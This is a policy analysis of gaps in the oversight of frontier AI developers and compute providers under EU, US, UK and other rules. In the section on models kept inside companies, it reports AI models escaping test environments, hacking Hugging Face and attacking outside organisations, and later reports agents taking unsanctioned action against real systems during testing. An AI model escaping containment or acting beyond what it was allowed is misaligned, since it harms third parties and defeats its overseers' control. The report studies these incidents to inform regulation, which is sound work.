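# Regulatory gaps in the oversight of AI models and of the computing infrastructure behind them

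## What is to be overseen, and what oversight requires

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. They train and run them in data centres that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and they rent much of this hardware from other companies. Governments in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China have begun to write rules for the models, and in some cases for the companies that supply the computing power, or compute. A regulatory gap exists where a public authority would need to know or do something about a frontier model but has no legal means to. Finding these gaps requires some knowledge of the hardware and the companies that own it.

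### From chips to users

The basic component is the AI chip, or accelerator, a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit of comparison. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of the role compute suppliers could play in regulation, defines the larger units. A node is a single computer, which may contain several accelerators. A cluster is a group of linked nodes that can work on one task together, and a data centre is the facility that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling.

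AI computing clusters have grown quickly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) used a cluster of 20,000 H100s as its example of an AI supercomputer. Such a cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre has over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of power, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

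A developer produces a model by training it, which means running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using a very large body of data. Each arithmetic step is one FLOP, and the total measures how much compute the run used. The highest estimate for any model so far is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in figures that Our World in Data published in December 2026. If all 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 were H100s, each could do about 10^15 operations per second at best, and the developer got 40% of that in practice, the run would take 9.4 × 10^26 ÷ (220,000 × 4 × 10^14) seconds, or about four months.

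This first and largest stage is called pre-training. Developers then improve the model with further training, which typically needs much less compute. The result is a file of parameters, or weights, that a computer can copy like any other file.

Running the finished model is called inference. The developer loads copies of the weights onto clusters, and users reach them through an app or an interface that lets other companies' software send requests. Sometimes a cloud company, rather than the developer, hosts that interface. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Serving a popular model takes thousands. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight and anyone with enough hardware can run it.

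How compute is divided between these activities matters for regulation, because a rule about training runs covers only the compute used in them. Older industry figures put inference at 80–90% of AI work, but they covered all kinds of machine learning. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts inference at only roughly half of the compute used in 2025 by OpenAI, a frontier developer, with research and training making up the other half. If the 2024 pattern held, most of the compute for research and training went to experiments rather than final training runs.

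### Who owns the machines

Oversight of a frontier model involves at least three parties. The developer designs and trains the model, decides when to release it and usually runs the service. The compute provider supplies large-scale compute to customers or to its own AI teams. The authority is any public body with legal powers over one or both of them. The developer and the compute provider are sometimes the same company, as the table shows. It gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five leading developers used at the end of 2025, counting each chip by its performance relative to an H100. The last column draws on Epoch AI's companion page, *AI Chip Owners*.

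| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Main source of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company, Meta, which also rents some |
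| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent company, SpaceX |

The largest owners of AI compute are the hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on a global scale. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. All except Meta rent out a large part of their compute. Google rents computing power to outside developers and also owns a frontier laboratory.

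Smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips are called neoclouds. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* lists CoreWeave, Crusoe, Core Scientific, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale as the leaders. Oversight should cover them despite their smaller size. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to Gibson (2026), *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure*.

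Some developers own data centres. Until SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the compute it used. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its own laboratory. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue by the third quarter. A company can therefore move from one category to another within months, and a rule that defines compute providers by their business model would have to account for such changes.

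Companies also rent computing capacity in chains. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers. The company that operates the machines may then know only the intermediary, while the intermediary knows the customer but does not control the building. Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave although it owns an enormous fleet. Ownership can also be hard to establish, since outside investors or the data centre's builder sometimes hold a share through a joint venture.

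### Why regulators look at compute

Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that regulating only how people use AI, as the law does with most products, would fall short for the most severe risks. Once copies of a model have spread, through publication or theft, it is very hard to find every computer that runs one. A small deployment can also do disproportionate damage, since someone who uses a model to design a pathogen needs to succeed only once. Both reasons support starting oversight while the model is still in development.

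Development has four main inputs: compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Compute is the easiest of them to govern, the same paper argues, because of four properties:

- It is detectable. Large clusters need big buildings, permits, cooling and as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. Algorithms are different: the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.
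- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and network connections.
- Few companies supply it. At the time of the paper one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips.

In the paper's comparison, by contrast, a trained model is hard to detect and quantify, which is much of the case for overseeing the hardware instead.

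The case depends on conditions that could each fail. One is that the models of concern continue to need a lot of compute. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point out that better algorithms and hardware steadily lower the cost of reaching any level of capability. They think the most capable models will still come from a few companies with the largest clusters, as long as extra compute keeps improving models. That helps if the concern is whoever is furthest ahead, but much less if it is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to assist with a biological weapon, because that level becomes cheaper to reach every year. Some specialised models never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train.

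Oversight also requires the work to stay in a few large, visible places. Training spread over many data centres would be harder to detect, and someone could hide a site underground or inside another industrial facility, though nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when Sastry and colleagues wrote. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer can also split the work among several providers or countries. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI had identified more than 60 very large AI data centres by July 2026, with capacity equal to about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That share is rough because the count includes unfinished sites, but most of the hardware is evidently outside these data centres.

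Finding a data centre does not reveal what runs in it. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Google and Meta, for instance, use a great deal of it to choose advertisements and recommend content. An authority that knew only who had large clusters would still need someone with access to the usage data to tell it which of them were training a frontier model.

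Finally, the model has to stay on machines that somebody can supervise. An open-weight model can run anywhere, and *Beyond Training* (2026) relays the argument that capable open-weight models make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete. This objection is strong against rules about inference but weaker against rules about training, since somebody had to train the model in a large cluster before releasing it.

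Giving more people access to data about computing also raises the chance of leaks, and officials and companies could abuse their control over compute. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield would therefore confine the rules to very large users and exempt small-scale and non-AI computing.

### Five questions for any rule

Banking is a useful model because the state has long had answers to the questions that matter in overseeing it. The table compares American bank supervision with oversight of the two kinds of company in this field on five of those questions.

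| Does an authority… | Banking | Developer of a frontier model | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| know who is active? | A firm needs a charter to take insured deposits | A register of companies that train or run such models | A register of companies with large clusters |
| receive information? | Banks file regular financial reports | Notice of large training runs, test results, accidents | Capacity, largest customers, compute they used |
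| have means to check it? | Examiners go through the books | Access to the model, the records and the staff | Inspection of records and sites |
| have power to require changes? | Orders to raise more capital | Orders to repair a safeguard | Orders to improve security or customer checks |
| have power to stop the activity? | Closure of the bank | A halt to training, or withdrawal of the model | Suspension of a service or of one customer |

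An answer counts as yes only if a public authority has the power in law and the company cannot opt out. Voluntary commitments don't count because a company can withdraw them, though they may change what it does, sometimes a great deal. Many answers will be partial. For example, a rule may cover training but not inference, or give an authority information about domestic companies but not foreign ones. In such cases, it is useful to record what the rule covers and what it leaves out.

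The questions build on one another to some extent. A power to halt a training run is of little use to an authority that learns of the run only when the developer announces it. The third question needs the closest scrutiny because a law can look complete without addressing it. If a developer must report its test results but nobody else can examine the model, the authority knows only what the developer chose to report. Heim and colleagues expect such self-reporting to become less reliable as the incentives to obscure results grow.

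The state supervises banks for their own soundness and also uses them to watch others. Under the rules against money laundering, a bank must establish who its customers are, keep records and act against suspicious payments. A compute provider could likewise both need supervision and serve as an intermediary through which an authority supervises developers. There are far fewer providers of frontier-scale compute than banks, which should make the task easier. But bank examiners have settled measures of a bank's soundness, while the amount of compute behind a model is only a rough proxy for how dangerous the model is.

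### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues divide the intermediary's work into four roles. They present the roles as a conceptual model rather than a finished policy, and whether each is technically feasible is a separate question.

As a securer, the provider protects the models and data on its machines from theft and attack, for example by guarding the building and controlling access to the hardware that stores model weights. The customer shares this responsibility, since a provider cannot make up for careless password use by the customer's staff.

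A computing provider acting as a record keeper retains basic information about who used its machines and how much. If an AI system later causes a large financial loss, investigators can identify from these records which customer was running it. Providers already collect much of this information for billing.

A provider acting as a verifier also checks who the customer is and whether the customer's account of its work is true. For example, a developer might say it is training several small models, which fall outside a reporting rule. The provider would compare that claim with the developer's pattern of computing use and flag the case if the pattern looked like one large training run.

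As an enforcer, the provider restricts or withdraws compute. For example, it might deny a developer access to a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government of the planned run. Enforcement does not have to follow from the provider's own checks, because the police may have information that the provider lacks. An authority may also respond to a violation with a fine, without cutting off compute.

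None of these roles includes reporting to government. A provider could keep records for years and hand them over only in response to a warrant, and Heim and colleagues think that this will often be the right arrangement. In other cases, such as a very large training run, the law might require the provider to report without being asked. A duty to keep records ensures that an authority has something to request, but the answer to the second question is yes only if the information reaches the authority.

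The roles address some of the five questions better than others. Record keeping helps an authority know who is active, verification lets it check what developers report, and enforcement lets it stop them. Security addresses none of the questions directly, but all the answers depend on it, because none of these arrangements covers a thief with a copy of the weights. None of the roles really supplies the power to require changes. A provider can deny a customer access to its machines until the customer complies, but someone else has to decide what is wrong with the model and order the developer to fix it.

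The scheme works best when the provider and developer are separate companies and neither depends heavily on the other. SpaceX would put about a third of its revenue at risk if it cut off Anthropic. At Google, the provider and developer belong to the same group. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties there too, so that no company can escape them by calling its use of compute internal. But when Google checks Google DeepMind, the company is again reporting on itself, so an authority that wants an independent check has to use its own inspectors.

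## Checking what the law requires of AI developers

Of the European Union, the United States and Britain, only the EU has rules in late 2026 that clearly give a public authority the right to examine a frontier developer's model for itself. California and New York have passed binding laws that mainly concern disclosure. The White House and the British government rely on agreements that companies can leave.

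### The EU's rules for models

The EU's AI Act uses the word "provider" for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, not for a company that supplies compute. The developer's obligations depend largely on how much compute went into training the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. Its developer must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

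The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and classes it as carrying "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it could do large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can also put a model below this threshold in the same class if its capabilities or impact are comparable. The threshold is low by current standards, as the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra is 94 times higher.

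Developers of such models have to come forward. Under Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that they will cross it. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class. Article 55, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, then sets four duties:

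- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that stem from the model's development.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains, the Commission could neither investigate developers nor fine them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to do both through its AI Office. Article 91 lets it demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and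 appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An implementing regulation, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, has set out the procedure for evaluations and proceedings since 10 August.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for measures against a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Its separate power to request compliance covers the documentation and representation duties in Articles 53 and 54, but not the duties in Article 55. So if the Commission thinks a developer's security is poor, it can fine the company for breaching Article 55, but it has to evaluate the model before it can order a specific repair.

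A developer that refuses one of these requests faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million. The same ceiling applies to withholding documents, supplying misleading ones or denying access to the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that the rules cover any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. But Articles 91 to 93 contain no power to enter a developer's premises or halt a training run.

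### Two state laws and two voluntary schemes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, every three months by default, of the risks they find in models they use internally.

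Any frontier developer, large or small, must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also notify the same office of a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law protects certain employees who report dangers. It gives no official the power to test a model, order a fix or stop a release.

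New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the Californian law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that they had occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so repeat offenders face higher maximums than in California. Unlike California, New York will also have a dedicated office, inside the state's financial regulator, to assess large developers and report on them every year.

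There is no equivalent federal statute. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors should check them against, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

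Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release. It has no statutory mandate to do this and relies on the developers' agreement, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out.

The table applies the five questions to all five regimes. Voluntary arrangements again count as a no.

| Does an authority… | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE (from January 2027) | White House Accord | UK testing |
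|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| know who is active? | Yes above 10^25 FLOP, but doubtful for models kept in-house | Partly: developers reveal themselves by publishing | Partly: a new office will assess large developers | No: six companies volunteered | No |
| receive information? | Yes: notices, incident reports, documents on request | Partly: incidents and summaries of internal risks | Partly: incidents and published protocols | No: disclosure is voluntary | No: developers share by agreement |
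| have means to check it? | Yes for the model, with no right to enter premises | No | Unclear until the office begins work | No: each company hires its own auditor | No: the institute tests by agreement |
| have power to require changes? | Yes, though for systemic risks only after an evaluation | No, except to hold a company to its own framework | No, beyond penalties for breaches | No | No |
| have power to stop the activity? | Partly: it can end sales but not training | No | No | No | No |

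### Twenty other jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and so have to govern models from elsewhere. These were the EU and nineteen others, including Japan, India, Brazil, South Korea, Kenya and Britain. (Including Britain is debatable because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.) Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched statute databases, official gazettes and regulators' guidance, relying on the original texts rather than summaries. They recorded every relevant provision in four areas: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions together with the detection of breaches, and incident reporting. If a complete search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

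The search found 101 instruments, 20 of them binding law. Sixteen jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all provisions are binding. Japan and Kenya address all four areas without any binding law, and South Africa addresses none of them. Fifteen of the 20 binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, so it can be hard to tell whether they apply to model developers or only to the businesses that use the models.

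Several of the counts bear directly on the five questions:

- Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with a named authority.
- Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample imposes a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated.
- Almost every public body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on what it finds.
- About four in five of the authorities involved have mandates older than general-purpose AI.

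South Korea comes closest to the EU. It is the only other jurisdiction in the sample that legally requires developers across the whole economy to assess risk.

The mapping is good evidence of what is written in law but little evidence of what happens in practice, because the researchers did not observe whether companies file their reports or whether regulators read them. The sample is not random, and it excludes defence and national security. The study's criteria also come partly from the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well, as the paper acknowledges. Still, the choice of criteria does not easily explain why binding duties on developers are so rare.

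### Figures that come from the developer

Critics often complain that regulators depend on what developers tell them, for example about how much compute they used to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the EU, the US and Britain had an independent technical means of verifying a developer's figure or detecting an undeclared training run.

False compute figures matter less for the largest models. A developer would have to hide 99% of the compute used for a model like GPT-6 Astra to bring it below the EU's threshold, and outside researchers already publish compute estimates. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about. False figures are a more serious problem for models close to a threshold, where an error of 20 or 30% could decide whether the duties apply.

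Statements about risk are much harder to check from outside. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had seen internal data and concluded in its review of the report that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too.

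The case shows that a careful outsider with internal data can reach a materially different answer from the company's own report, and that the public cannot judge between them when the key evidence is blacked out. It does not show bad faith, since the quantity is hard to estimate and Anthropic gave a critic access and allowed it to publish an unflattering result.

An authority investigating the same question would have had mixed success. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. The state also has no right to inspect the underlying data, so it would first need to suspect a violation. The European Commission could demand the data under Article 91 of the AI Act if it needed them to assess compliance with the Act. Testing the model under Article 92 would probably not have settled the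 question, because no test of a single model would reveal how fast the company's research was moving.

There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble when a company controls the evidence. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a company that sells an AI system and chooses two things: how open to inspection it will be, and how much effort *e* it will put into preventing harm. Customers insist on a minimum of openness, and the company supplies exactly that minimum. Its effort then follows from the penalties it expects:

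*e* = (penalty ÷ cost of effort) × (*H* + *Δ*)

Here *H* is the company's exposure through evidence that it and its customers produce, and *Δ* is the exposure that independent audits add. Effort stops rising once it has eliminated the harm. In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the company does nothing. If customers cannot easily switch to a competitor and nobody else audits the company, the company reduces the chance to 37%, though society would be better off if it eliminated the harm. Easier switching lowers the chance to 27%, and adding strong audit rights lowers it to zero.

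The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that auditors find usable evidence. In the model, sufficiently strong audit rights work even when customers are locked in, but documentation alone can satisfy the visible requirement while leaving much of the harm in place. By that standard, Article 92 is the most important provision in any of the five regimes, as long as the Commission uses it.

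The European Commission also has sources of information that developers do not control. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on a developer's model. It also describes a panel of 60 independent experts, whose formal alerts can trigger an evaluation.

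### Duties that begin late

Critics also object that the law applies only once a model is finished or on sale, by which time the developer may have used it for months and a thief may have copied it. This is true of most of the rules. SB 53 does not require notice of a training run, and it requires a public report only when the model is released. In the twenty-jurisdiction study, fewer than one in three provisions on risk assessment applied before a model's release, and only 14 of those placed the duty on a developer.

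It is much less convincing against the EU. On the hardware assumed earlier, a four-month run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 32 hours and 10^26 after 13 days. Even a developer that claimed not to have foreseen crossing the threshold would have to notify the Commission by around day 15. In practice the notice should come sooner. According to Recital 112, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance, so they normally know at the outset that a run will cross the threshold.

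The Commission's FAQ goes further and treats the systemic-risk duties as applying from the moment a model meets the threshold, which frontier models do very early in training. The Act gives models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Early notice gives the Commission time to prepare, but the Commission cannot order the developer to pause. It also learns little about what a model will be able to do from being notified that training will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and nobody can evaluate capabilities that the model does not yet have.

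### Models that stay inside the company

The EU's rules apply to models that a developer places on the Union market. In its FAQ, the Commission interprets this to include models that a company uses only internally, if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the Union.

Suppose a developer keeps its best model in-house and uses it to write code for experiments on the next one. The company could argue that this is research and that no customer depends on it. The Commission could reply that the next model is the product. The guidelines behind the FAQ are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. California's SB 53 is clearer because it expressly covers catastrophic risk from internal use, but the state receives only the developer's own summary.

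The EU is now testing how far its rules apply before a model is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews' report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings to open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirms only that it is assessing the replies.

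The companies' best defence is the exemption for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". In *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reads Article 2(8) as putting such models outside the Act altogether. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no case.

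The opposing view, that the law applies before release, starts from Article 55, which obliges a developer to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The reference to development would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources take this view and suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

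*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The argument that the exemption therefore does not apply, because hacking Hugging Face affected the real world, looks weaker. The phrase refers to temporary trials that a company conducts outside the laboratory, and neither company seems to have planned one.

Much may depend on whether the model involved in an incident was already on sale in the EU. If it was, the exemption is hard to invoke, because the words "before they are placed on the market" no longer describe the model. If it was not, the Commission must rely on the broader reading of Article 55, which no court has yet considered. If the narrow reading prevails, a developer could let an unreleased model cause damage outside the company without breaching the Act's rules for models, though ordinary laws on computer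 misuse and liability would still apply.

SB 53 might not have required developers to report these incidents either. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and theft of, or tampering with, model weights where someone is hurt. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody would be reportable only under this last heading, if at all. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, Gomez and colleagues (2026) compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found that neither law requires developers to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to count.

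### Small regulators

The AI Office has about 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If those 40 were divided among only the five leading developers, there would be eight people for each, and the Office has many other companies to supervise. Eight people can read a lot of documents, but they would struggle to test a series of new models in depth while also preparing a case that could end up in court. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

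*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that the Act splits enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities, which could slow intervention. The AI Office handles systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and national authorities handle most others. If one company's agent runs on another company's model, an incident could therefore involve several regulators, each with part of the evidence.

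The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic give some idea of the pace. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, formal requests went to both companies in October, and a decision to open proceedings may come in December or January, about half a year after the disclosure. Staffing explains at most part of this delay, because the Commission had no powers until August and started with documents the companies had volunteered.

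Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in early September that the Office had already sent requests to selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Office's expert panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The Office calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it keeps its formal powers for cases where they fail. This is a sensible way to use a small staff if developers are candid, but it wastes time if they are not.

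### Commitments that a company can leave

Voluntary schemes can provide information that no law has yet secured. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during testing. The British government learned of these events first-hand, without the power to compel anyone. Anthropic also gave METR access to its data voluntarily.

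But the company decides how far such access goes. In METR's case it also decided how much of the evidence the public could see. In the European investigations, OpenAI and Anthropic chose which documents to supply at first. These did not satisfy the AI Office, which could then insist on more, whereas Britain's institute could only have asked again.

Burnat and Davidson cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found widespread partial compliance with AI companies' earlier commitments to the White House, and reporting that often amounted to marketing. The 2026 Accord has deadlines and outside auditors, which should make failures easier to spot. It would be stronger if the auditors answered to someone other than the company that pays them. Until then, the Accord's answers in the table remain "no," even if all six companies meet both deadlines.

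The EU also has a voluntary element, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which critics sometimes describe in the same terms. The Code sets out in detail how developers can meet the Act's duties. Schwab and colleagues point out that the Code binds only signatories, and that recent amendments removed the Commission's power to extend it to everyone. But a developer that refuses to sign must still meet Article 55 and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, whereas a company that abandons the White House Accord has no such duty. The Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code.

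### Whether models are the right target

Some scholars think stronger rules of this kind would still miss much of the danger. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act treats a model as a fixed product, with stable risks and a clear division of responsibility between the companies that make it and those that use it. This description doesn't fit AI agents well, because they pursue goals over many steps with little human supervision.

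Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its offices, at first at a loss. An improved version did substantially better. The same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish when the Wall Street Journal installed it. A test in Anthropic's offices would not have predicted this, because much of the failure came from the new setting and the people in it. This case has been used to argue that regulators need ways to monitor agents in use and intervene when necessary, which occasional evaluations do not provide.

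The policy analyst Anton Leicht reaches a similar conclusion on political grounds. According to Schwab and colleagues, he doubts that countries without a frontier developer can constrain American laboratories at all, and thinks these countries should focus on how people deploy AI. Others would regulate the developing company as a whole, including all its models and internal practices.

These arguments support adding rules more than dropping existing ones. Some dangerous properties arise in training, whatever happens later. Schwab and colleagues give the example of a model's ability to generate sexual imagery of children. That ability depends on the model's training data and safety tuning, and it can do harm wherever the model is used. Rules about deployment would also have barely applied to the July incidents, since neither model was working for a customer at the time. METR's finding, however,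 is a better argument for looking beyond individual models, because it concerned what was happening inside a company.

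## Checking what the law requires of compute providers

The EU's AI Act places its duties for frontier models on the developer, even when another company hosts the weights. Neither the EU nor the United States has a general rule requiring compute providers to tell a public authority who is training or running such models on their machines. The United States began to create such a rule in October 2023 but abandoned it in January 2025, before its requirements for cloud companies took effect.

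Cloud providers and data centre operators must obey laws on energy, cybersecurity, privacy, illegal content and competition. Some of these laws give officials stronger powers than the AI Act does, such as the right to enter a building. But these laws serve other purposes, and officials learn very little about AI from them.

### The duties in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. The requirement applied to developers with their own data centres as well as to cloud companies.

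Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines stood in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The networking condition picks out machines that can work together on one task, because chips training a model together must constantly exchange results. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the computing threshold. Colossus 1 would have passed it easily, but Sastry and colleagues' example cluster of 20,000 H100s would have reached only a fifth of it.

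The order dealt less directly with cloud companies' foreign customers. It directed Commerce to propose regulations within 90 days that would require American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The companies would also have to collect such reports from foreign firms that resold their services.

The provisional definition of such a model left a gap because it covered only models that needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. Suppose a foreign company rented 90,000 H100s, just too few to reach that threshold, and ran them at 40% of their theoretical speed. It would pass 10^26 operations after 32 days, but its provider would not have had to report the run. A definition based only on total operations would have covered it.

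### What the Commerce Department did

| Date | Step | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2024 | Compulsory survey of companies developing or planning the largest models | Defense Production Act | Companies sent in answers |
| 29 January 2024 | Proposed rule on cloud companies' foreign customers | Emergency economic powers | Comments closed on 29 April 2024; no final rule |
| 11 September 2024 | Proposed rule on quarterly reports about models and clusters | Defense Production Act | Comments closed on 11 October 2024; no final rule |

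Only the survey produced any reports. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which contains the September proposal, explains that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent the survey to companies it had identified as developers or likely developers of powerful models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon may have received it, because they build models as well as renting out compute. Since the bureau selected companies for their model development, it had no obvious reason to send the survey to a neocloud that only rented out chips.

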